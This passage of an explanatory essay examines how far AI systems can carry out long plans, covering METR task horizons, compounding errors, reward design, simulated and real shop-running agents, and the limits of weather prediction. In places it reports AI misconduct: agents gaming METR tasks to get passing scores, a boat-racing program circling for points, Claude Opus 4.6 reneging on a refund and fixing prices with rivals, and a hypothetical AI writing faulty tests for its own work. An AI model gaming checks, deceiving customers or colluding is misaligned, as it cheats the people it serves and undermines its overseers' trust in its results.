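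Another approach is to leave the weights unchanged and have the model read its history. At Barak and Edelman's rate, a context window (the text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens would hold about half a year of what one worker reads and hears. A ten-year programme would produce 20 million tokens for every person who worked on it, which is too much for that window, so the model needs notes.

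An AI that relies on notes can lose much of what it has learned. Suppose it rewrites its summary of a project every month and each important fact has a 98% chance of surviving the rewrite. After ten years, about 9% of the facts from the first month are left. The system can avoid this by keeping every note, but then it has to realise in year nine that a remark from year two matters before it will search for that remark. It also can't record knowledge that it can't put into words. The nurses who recognised infections in premature babies could not at first explain how they did it, so their notes from that time would not have taught anyone else.

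The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that the ability to learn on the job is the main thing separating human employees from AI systems. In his view, people are useful at work less because of raw intelligence than because they build up context and learn from their failures. He compares an AI's reliance on notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving written instructions to the next, who has never touched the instrument. He thinks no instructions would be good enough to teach someone to play this way.

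Patel thinks that if developers solve continual learning, copies of a model working throughout the economy could bring what they learn back to that one model, which would then be learning every job at once. He calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", a phrase Reed quotes with approval. But Reed has doubts about how anyone would get there. AI researchers working inside a data centre might invent many methods of continual learning, but they would need a wide range of real problems to tell the good ones from the bad.

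David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who also worked on the plasticity study, are more optimistic. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI has got most of what it can from human text and should now learn mainly from its own actions. Their agents would learn from long streams of experience instead of short conversations. Rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam results, rather than from a person's opinion of an answer.

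Their approach answers Patel and Reed while sharing their view that text alone is not enough. It suits a health adviser well, because heart rates change within weeks, but it suits the drug company's board less well. An agent that learned from its own ten-year programmes would get its first reward in year ten. Until then, its developers would have to reward it for early signs of success, which raises the same problem as irregular heartbeats did. Continual learning would still make the AI better at running a programme, as it does for a human director. It would also help the AI notice sooner that a plan was going wrong. If the plan leaves room for later decisions, noticing a year earlier may be worth more than choosing slightly better at the start.

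### Could AI make up for narrow training?

AI could ease the burden of knowledge without carrying out a long-term plan. In Jones's model, a chemist who learns 60 of her field's 200 units of knowledge needs three colleagues to cover the rest. If an AI reliably supplied the other 140, she could work alone. Her narrow training would then be only a small disadvantage, and productivity would grow faster under Jones's formula.

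The argument depends on the word "reliably", because if she can't tell whether the AI is right about the 140 units, she still needs the colleagues. If learning enough to check a field takes a tenth as long as mastering it, she has to learn only 14 more units instead of 140. Nobody knows the real fraction, and it probably differs a lot between subjects.

An AI's expertise is easiest to check in mathematics. Suppose an AI wrote 700 manuscripts with claimed proofs in dozens of specialities, each of which usually takes a mathematician years to enter. If most of the proofs held up, the AI would have worked in more specialities than any person could learn.

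The AI could write some of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. For these, mathematicians would mainly have to check that the formal statement meant what the manuscript claimed. The other proofs could contain errors that only a specialist would notice. A referee who read one manuscript a week would need more than thirteen years to read all 700. Every speciality would also need a suitable referee, so for results not checked in Lean, much of the burden of knowledge would move from the people who find proofs to the people who read them.

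The drug company has nothing like Lean to check its plans. An AI that had read everything could send its directors 700 proposals for the next decade, each drawing on more chemistry and medicine than any director knows, but they would still have to pick one and wait to see whether it worked.

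## How long a plan can AI systems carry out today?

An AI that could write a good ten-year plan for the drug company might still fail to carry it out. No AI system has pursued a plan for close to ten years, so the evidence comes from shorter work. Researchers have tested AI on software tasks that take a skilled person minutes or days, on simulated businesses, on a real shop and on a few large programming and research projects.

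### How METR measures the length of a task

The best-known measure is the task time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR first pays skilled people to complete each task as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful completion times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long.

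An AI agent, which is a language model with software that lets it run programs and react to the results, then tries each task six times. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score them automatically. Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's results. If t is the time a person needs, the agent's chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)ᵇ)

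where T is the 50% horizon and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals T, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and equals T × 4^(−1/b), which is a quarter of T if b is 1 and much less if b is smaller.

An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, but its odds vary from task to task. METR measured GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon refers to how long people take, and agents that succeed are typically several times faster.

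METR also does not count a set of separate problems as one long task. A thousand maths problems that take an hour each are one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do one each. A long task, as METR uses the term, is more like debugging a complicated program, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

Completing one of METR's tasks resembles carrying out a plan, because later steps depend on earlier ones. But METR chooses the goal, and its software can check the result as soon as the agent stops, so a long time horizon on these tasks is not evidence of foresight.

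### The latest values

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task collection from 170 to 228 and published new estimates for 14 models. The first four rows of the table come from that release. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

| Model | 50% task time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
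| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (May 2026) | At least 16 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because it has too few tasks that the best models cannot do. The January collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the other 26.

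The bigger problem with the last row is that the result depends on how cheating is counted. Some agents cheat, for example by finding a way to get a passing score without doing the work. METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using its usual method, which counts cheating attempts as failures. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

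The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. In METR's January estimates, the horizons double every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR, however, notes that its hired testers don't know the project and that an experienced employee would probably finish sooner, which would lower the horizons.

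If the horizon on software tasks kept doubling every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to 2,000, roughly a working year, in a little over two years. The drug company's directors could infer little from this about whether an AI could choose their next disease, because METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to tasks such as self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths.

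In November 2026 METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one new task, models designed tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks are closer to the directors' job than debugging is, because no program can mark the answer.

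### How small errors add up

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggested that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with performing any single one. Errors compound, as they do in a long chain of predictions. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and mistakes can't be repaired, the chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | Steps with a 50% chance of finishing | Steps with an 80% chance of finishing |
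|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right can do a task ten times as long as one that gets 99% right, but a test of single steps would barely show the difference. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this makes progress look slower than it is, because small gains on short tests can mean large gains in the length of work a model can finish.

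The researchers also tested whether models fail at long tasks because they plan badly or because they make mistakes carrying out the plan. To separate the two, they gave the models the plan and all the knowledge it required. Each model got a dictionary that matched common words to numbers. At every turn, the researchers named some words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Each turn was easy on its own, and a program checked every total.

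Larger models kept the running total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. All of them became less accurate as the task went on, partly because they had more text to process. Earlier mistakes also led to new ones. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes the more wrong totals their history contained. Making the models bigger did not fix this, but letting them reason at length before answering did. GPT-5 with reasoning could carry out more than a thousand steps in a single turn.

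The simple formula can overestimate how long a plan an agent can carry out, because one error may make the next more likely, or underestimate it, because agents repair some of their mistakes. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but catches nine out of ten errors before they do any damage can carry out as long a plan as one that errs on 0.1%. Kwa and colleagues attribute the rising horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

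At the drug company, an agent can fix a mistake only if it notices it in time. An agent that writes a faulty line of code gets an error message within seconds, but one that chooses the wrong disease to target in year one might complete every later step perfectly and still fail.

### Does a constant failure rate fit the evidence?

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to METR's results. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then halves every time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, much as a radioactive material decays:

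p(t) = 2^(−t/T)

The model predicts every other horizon from T, the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth as long. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours could thus do 14 minutes of work with 99% reliability. Ord found that the model fitted METR's early data well, but said that nobody knew whether it would hold for other tasks.

Claude Opus 4.5 is hard to reconcile with Ord's model. Before the January update, METR estimated its 50% horizon at 289 minutes. Under Ord's model, its 80% horizon would then be about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes, or 0.09 times the 50% horizon. METR's curve passes through both measured points if b is about 0.58, and its predictions differ greatly from those of Ord's model on either side of the 50% mark.

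| Length of task for a person | Success predicted by Ord's model | Success on METR's fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 33% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was therefore less reliable on short tasks than Ord's model predicts, and probably more capable on long ones.

The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose 55% of tasks suit an AI system and 45% do not, and that its success rate on each kind follows Ord's model exactly, with a half-life of 2,000 minutes on the suitable tasks and 30 minutes on the others. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about 279 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 25 minutes, which is close to what METR found. The system fails nearly half of the unsuitable tasks that are 25 minutes long, but completes over 90% of the suitable ones that are four hours long.

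GPT-5's results support this, since it always passed a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third. Trying again may therefore not make a long plan succeed. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, ten attempts would almost certainly produce one, but an agent that fails a third of the tasks every time will still fail them on the tenth attempt.

Some of the gap also comes from how horizons are measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. He found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls in this range, so a small change in its success rate can move that figure a long way.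 A few broken tasks that no agent could pass would also lower an 80% horizon more than a 50% one.

Newer models may be closer to Ord's prediction. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours. The model's 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, so its 80% horizon is at most a quarter as long. But METR considers the 50% horizon too high to measure properly, so this comparison is a weak test of any formula.

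Ord is still right that a planner who needs high reliability can trust an agent only with tasks much shorter than its headline horizon. But his exact figure of 0.32 does not seem to hold in general, and it was much too high for Claude Opus 4.5.

### How agents do on real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. The instructions are complete and don't change halfway through, and a program can check whether the agent succeeded. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the grading covers the quality of the whole result, not just what software can test.

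OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the success rate of agents in the company's own research rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. It puts their success rate at 79% for monitoring the training of a model but only 35% for launching it. OpenAI's researchers set the goals. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that the agents still struggled to plan experiments and exercise research judgement, and that seemingly finished work could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

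Fitting a METR-style curve to the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.12, again far below 0.32. Naam also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, although he first raises the company's success rates to allow for vague or impossible requests. He gets about nine minutes from similar data from Google. He calculates that projections based on METR's chart are 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's.

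Those multiples are less certain than the minutes. Naam compares real work with a time horizon projected from a general index of AI capability, not one METR measured, so some of the gap could be an error in the projection. Some of it comes from how people define a two-hour task. METR's testers are new to each task, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster.

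In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) also tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None of the six, which included the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch set the tasks and judged the results by its own standard, which may be too strict, but an employer's standard can be too strict as well.

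### Why long tasks are hard to train for

Developers improve agents largely through reinforcement learning. When the reward comes only at the end of a task, the training signal shrinks as the task gets longer, as Barak and Edelman describe. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, an untrained agent needs about 169 attempts on average to get through a hundred steps once, and more than 28,000 to get through two hundred.

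Developers also often make distant rewards count for less. They multiply a reward by a discount factor, γ, for every step before it arrives, so a reward k steps away has a weight of γᵏ. With γ at 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one, and a reward a thousand steps away has a weight of about 0.00004. Training with this discount gives an agent almost no incentive to prepare for rewards that far away.

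The developer could set γ to 1 to count early and late rewards equally, but chance would then make it harder to tell which decisions helped. Suppose a good decision at the start adds 1 to the final score, while each later step adds or subtracts about 1 at random. Over a thousand steps, the random effects typically shift the score by about 32. The developer would have to compare roughly 8,000 attempts that made the good decision with 8,000 that did not to see the difference clearly. With ten steps, about 80 of each would be enough. A low discount factor filters out this noise, along with any real long-term effects.

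In 2018 OpenAI described how it dealt with this in OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. A game lasts about 45 minutes and takes around 20,000 moves. During training, OpenAI raised the discount factor γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, so that a reward lost half its weight after about five minutes instead of 46 seconds. Even at the higher setting, a win at the end of the game counted for only about 0.25% of its full value at the opening move. The program still beat the reigning world champions in 2019.

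It could do so because OpenAI also rewarded it for intermediate results, such as collecting gold and killing opponents. Such rewards arrive sooner, but a program can learn to collect them without pursuing the actual goal. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets repeatedly. It scored about 20% more than human players without ever finishing the race.

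*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) offers a mathematical remedy. It shows that intermediate rewards leave the best strategy unchanged if they equal the change in some score for the agent's situation, adjusted for the discount factor. If the boat gains points for getting nearer the finish and loses them for moving away, a full circle earns nothing. Any score will preserve the best strategy, but it speeds up learning only if it is a reasonable guide to the final result. A game designer can measure the distance to the finish, whereas the directors have no such measure of how close they are to a successful drug.

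Splitting the task into subgoals can help even more. Suppose the developer can check the agent's work after every ten steps and restart it from the last good point. With a 60% chance of passing each ten-step stage, the agent would finish all hundred steps after about 17 ten-step attempts on average, instead of 169 attempts at the whole task. Software suits this approach because developers can save a program's state and test each part. A drug company can also divide its programme into stages, but it can't go back to an earlier one.

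A developer can also train a model on short tasks and hope the skills carry over to longer ones. Barak and Edelman expect most powerful systems to learn this way, and they point out that language models already do. These models are trained to predict one token at a time, yet they can write a coherent essay. The same effect probably helps agents with METR's long tasks, since an agent that has learned to read error messages and test its own code can use both skills whether a task takes ten minutes or ten hours.

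Skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones more easily than a willingness to give up a reward now for later ones. Barak and Edelman imagine an AI programmer that is trained with a reward each time its code passes a test. Once deployed, it also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test, accept a failure now, and pass easily from then on. They think it would not do this, because training rewarded each task separately and never taught it to sacrifice one reward for later ones. They regard this as good for safety, but it would be a weakness for a drug company, whose programmes pay off late. However, Barak and Edelman treat the AI as a near-perfect maximiser of its training reward, and they concede in a footnote that short training episodes could produce long-term goals by accident.

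### Running a shop

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the AI-testing company Andon Labs, has AI agents run a simulated vending machine business. An agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep its machine. It has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the cash. Each task is simple, but one run can involve more than 20 million tokens, far more than the agent can read at once, so it has to keep notes. The researchers set the goal of making money, and the simulation kept the accounts.

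Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with. Every model had runs that went wrong, often after it assumed that a delivery had arrived early or forgot an order. Some never recovered. One agent decided that its business had closed, and when it was still charged the daily fee, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as theft. The breakdowns were not clearly connected to when an agent's memory filled up, so a larger memory might not have prevented them.

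Andon Labs made the test harder in *Vending-Bench 2* (2025), which runs for a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge or fail to deliver. Gemini 3 Pro led at launch with an average final balance of about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000.

Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance after one year, also behaved badly. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay, and in a version with several competing machines it arranged with its rivals to fix prices. Unlike a real shopkeeper, it had no reason to worry about what customers would think the following year, because the simulation ended after one.

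Agents can stay on course over a simulated year of vending much better than they could in early 2025. But the job takes less foresight than one might expect of a year-long job, because an agent that sets a bad price sees the effect on sales within days, and it faces the same few decisions hundreds of times. In both respects, the job is more like a fire commander's career than a single ten-year drug programme.

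Anthropic tried the same thing with real goods in *Project Vend* (2025), letting Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic set the goal of making a profit, Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves, and both companies could follow the accounts. The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to below $800. Employees talked Claude into discounts, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. When someone questioned the discounts, Claude announced a plan to end them but was offering them again within days.

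A second phase later in 2025 used newer models, better tools for tracking stock and customers, and a rule that the agent must check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic gave part of the credit to the procedures. It gave much less to an AI "chief executive" it had appointed to supervise the shopkeeper, which approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Because Anthropic changed so much at once, the improvement can't be credited to the models alone. Claude had known from the beginning that a shop should charge more than it pays, but it had trouble sticking to this when a customer asked nicely, and a fixed procedure partly corrected that.

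### Projects that take people months

The largest projects that agents have completed are mostly in software. In 2026, AI agents helped port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to a different programming language in 11 days. Bun's developers chose the goal, and the existing program was a detailed standard for the new one, because both should do the same thing with the same input. The developers could divide the code into parts, let many agents work at once, and run Bun's large collection of tests after every change.

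Research is a harder test when agents are given only a question to answer. In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not recall the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

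There are only two cases, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else approaches their question differently. But the pattern matches what METR and OpenAI found. The agents could write the code and run the experiments, but fell short in deciding which experiments were worth running and what the results meant. The drug company's directors spend nearly all their time on those judgments and hardly any on coding or running experiments.

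## How far ahead can a chaotic system be predicted or steered?

An AI that carried out every step of a plan perfectly could still fail because the world changed in ways it couldn't foresee. Chaos is one source of such changes. A system is chaotic if two almost identical starting states soon lead to very different outcomes, even when the system follows fixed rules with no randomness. Mathematicians call this sensitivity to initial conditions, and the weather is the best-known example.

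Suppose a forecaster measures the present state of a system with a small error e₀, and errors grow at a steady rate λ. After a time t, the error in the forecast is e₀ × exp(λt). The forecast stays useful until this reaches the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, a. Setting the two equal and solving for time gives the forecast horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(a/e₀)

If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 a day. A forecaster who starts with an error of half a degree and can tolerate five degrees can predict between six and seven days ahead. Instruments a thousand times better would add ln(1,000)/0.35, or about 20 days. To gain another 20, she would need instruments a million times better than her first ones. Similarly, a thousandfold increase in computing lets a chess program search only a few half-moves further.

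Halving λ would double the horizon, but λ depends on the system, so no instrument can change it. The formula also works only while errors are small. July temperatures in one city stay within a limited range, so the error stops growing once the forecast is no better than a July day picked at random from the records.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) applied this reasoning to an idealised pinball table in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Three round disks stand in a triangle, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them. The table is flat and has no friction, so simple geometry determines the ball's path.

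Two balls moving on parallel paths a tiny distance apart hit a disk of radius R at slightly different points, where the angle of the surface differs by at least that distance divided by R. Reflection doubles the difference in angle. When the balls reach the next disk, a distance L away, the gap between them has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R. Heninger uses disks with a radius of 2 cm, placed 5 cm apart, so the gap grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

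| Uncertainty in the ball's position at launch | Bounces until it exceeds 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 thousandth of a millimetre | 7 |
| 1 millionth of a millimetre | 11 |
| The width of an atom | 12 |

Even if a player aimed the ball at the centre of a disk with atomic precision, the ball could miss the disk completely after 12 bounces. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path any further, because quantum mechanics makes a more precise launch impossible.

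The exact number of bounces is debatable. For an 80-gram steel ball, the uncertainty principle alone would allow a launch precise to much less than the width of an atom, which by the same arithmetic would give a little over 20 bounces. In practice, the vibration of the atoms in the ball and the disks would prevent such precision. But this hardly affects the conclusion, because even a ten-million-fold improvement in precision adds only about ten bounces. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues more generally that chaos puts some important facts about the future beyond the reach of any intelligence.

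### Why perfect data might not be enough

In the simple formula, better measurements always extend the horizon, although each extension takes more effort than the last. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969) that in some fluids, better measurements eventually stop extending the horizon. He proposed that these fluids follow fixed rules but are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems".

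The atmosphere contains movements of every size, from storms a thousand kilometres across to gusts of a few metres. Lorenz argued that errors in the small movements double faster than errors in the large ones, and then spread to the larger ones. A forecaster who adds weather stations can track smaller movements, but the remaining errors are in even smaller ones, where they grow even faster.

In *The Real Butterfly Effect* (2020), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder illustrates this with a simple series. Suppose a forecast is good for five days, and halving the distance between measurements adds two and a half days. Halving it again adds one and a quarter, and so on. The total is

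5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 days

so a forecaster with perfect measurements at every point on a grid, however fine, would never get past day ten. If each halving had added five days, as it might in ordinary chaos, ten halvings would have extended the horizon to 55 days. In Lorenz's case they extend it to 9.995.

Tim Palmer, Andreas Döring and Gregory Seregin argued in *The real butterfly effect* (2014) that Lorenz used "butterfly effect" to mean this absolute barrier, not the ordinary sensitivity that most people now mean by it. Nobody has proved that the barrier exists in the standard equations for three-dimensional fluids.

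A finite limit on how far ahead a flow can be predicted exists only if errors grow fast enough at small scales, and researchers disagree about whether they do. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports the main objection to Lorenz's model, that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for a kind of turbulence that doesn't fit it. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) found that in two-dimensional flow the interaction of many small movements can make the large ones more predictable.

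Butterflies may also matter less to forecasts than ordinary errors about large weather systems. A tiny percentage error in a storm a thousand kilometres wide involves far more energy than any butterfly. Durran and Gingrich (2014) compared a modified version of Lorenz's model with detailed simulations of two winter storms, and suggest that these large-scale errors often limit forecasts before errors from the smallest scales have had time to grow.

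### How far ahead can forecasters predict the weather?

Lorenz (1975) pointed out that the theory shows that predictability will decay, but not how fast. Meteorologists have had to estimate the rate from computer models and from their own forecasts, which they can check every day.

As a rule of thumb, weather forecasters have gained about a day of range per decade, so a six-day forecast today is about as good as a five-day forecast was ten years ago. Day-to-day weather forecasts now remain useful for about nine or ten days. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) lists earlier estimates of how much further they could go.

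| How researchers estimated the limit | Result |
|---|---|
| Errors doubled every five days in a simple model from 1966 | About two weeks |
| Researchers cut the starting error of modern forecasts tenfold | About 15 days outside the tropics |
| Researchers ran a detailed model twice from almost the same state | 17 days outside the tropics, over 20 in them |
| Forecasters averaged many slightly different forecasts | About 23 days |

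The second estimate means that a tenfold improvement in data would extend forecasts by only about five days. Under the simple formula, this gain corresponds to errors doubling every day and a half. At a gain of one day per decade, those five days would take about half a century.

The last estimate is longer partly because averaging removes details that nobody could predict. *Living with the butterfly effect*, an article from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), explains that the horizon lengthens when forecasters predict averages over larger areas and longer periods. By 2013, ECMWF could predict the Madden-Julian Oscillation, a band of cloud and rain that travels east around the tropics, up to about 27 days ahead, having gained roughly a day of range every year since 2004. Its forecasts of the ocean temperatures linked to El Niño extend months ahead.

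A two-week limit therefore applies to questions such as whether it will rain in Stockholm on a particular Tuesday. Forecasts of whether the next month will be drier than usual concern a slower process and can sometimes be useful.

### What AI has added

Since about 2022, AI models have matched or beaten the best physics-based weather forecasts on many common measures, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. The models learn from about 40 years of weather records. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an older estimate that forecasting from data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed forecasters would look for a past day almost identical to today and see what followed. Neural networks learn general patterns instead, so they need far less data. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims about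 what AI can't predict.

But the new models haven't clearly broken the two-week limit for daily weather. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* that such models excel at forecasts up to about 15 days ahead. When the researchers ran nine leading models for a simulated year, some produced physically impossible weather, some drifted from a realistic climate, and some stopped reproducing the seasons.

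AI forecasts do better at longer range when developers don't train the models to predict details. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather. The model performed about as well as ECMWF's physics-based forecasts and beat them on several measures five to six weeks ahead. In *Long-Range Distillation* (2025), researchers used one AI model to generate more than 10,000 years of artificial weather, then trained a second model on it to forecast weeks ahead in a single step. After they adapted the second model to real conditions, it was about as skillful as ECMWF's system. These are advances, but the AI models have so far only matched or slightly outdone existing forecasts at this range.

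Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that AI weather models also lack Lorenz's butterfly effect. In a physics-based simulation, very small errors grow very quickly in the first day or two, whereas in the AI models they grow slowly and steadily. The researchers attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast air movements. The models learn how those movements affect large weather systems on average, but don't reproduce the errors the movements would introduce.

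Restoring the missing detail made forecasts worse. The AI model Pangu-Weather comes in four versions, which forecast in steps of 24, six, three or one hours. Errors in the one-hour version grew much more like those in a physics-based simulation, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. Some of that gap may arise simply because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and so has more chances to make mistakes. But the pattern also appeared in a simplified system where the researchers could change the training data and the step size separately.

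### Has AI broken the two-week limit?

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast from the recorded weather and compared it with what actually happened. They then adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error and repeated this many times.

The adjustments cut the average squared error ten days ahead by 86%, and each of the 732 forecasts improved by at least 77%. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, adjusted using 32 days of later weather, predictions 15 days ahead were about as accurate as ordinary ones five days ahead. These forecasts met the usual standard for practical skill up to 27.5 days ahead and still had some skill after 33 days.

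No forecaster could have made these forecasts at the time, because Vonich and Hakim needed to know the following weeks' weather to find the right starting states. They acknowledge this and claim only that such starting states exist. They argue that if the atmosphere became unpredictable after two weeks, no starting state should lead to a good forecast of day 30.

That argument works only if the adjustments corrected mistakes in the weather records. They could instead have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, the average reduction in error peaked at 21%, four days ahead, compared with 62% for GraphCast at the same range. Pangu-Weather uses less of the information in each starting state, which explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

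Vonich and Hakim have since become more doubtful. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they kept the recorded starting state and adjusted GraphCast itself for each of 36 forecasts. Over ten days, this cut the error by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got from adjusting the starting state. Adjusting the model separately for each day of the forecast cut the error by 87%. If adjusting the model reduces the error about as much as adjusting the starting state, a better fit can't show which of them was wrong.

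They also repeated the first experiment, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved Pangu-Weather's forecast too. GraphCast's improvement from the new starting states fell from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%. This suggests most of the original gain was specific to GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim now say they are unsure whether the 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit, because they can't tell where real correction ends and overfitting begins. Overfitting means adjusting a model so closely to one set of data that it captures accidents as well as patterns.

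Another problem is that GraphCast doesn't reproduce the butterfly effect. If small errors do grow that way in the real atmosphere, a test with GraphCast may miss the barrier that Lorenz described. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small errors may have little effect on large weather systems, in which case the omission is correct. Their experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations. The result weakens confidence in an exact two-week limit, but doesn't give forecasters a way to predict the weather a month ahead.

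### Does better reasoning stop paying off?

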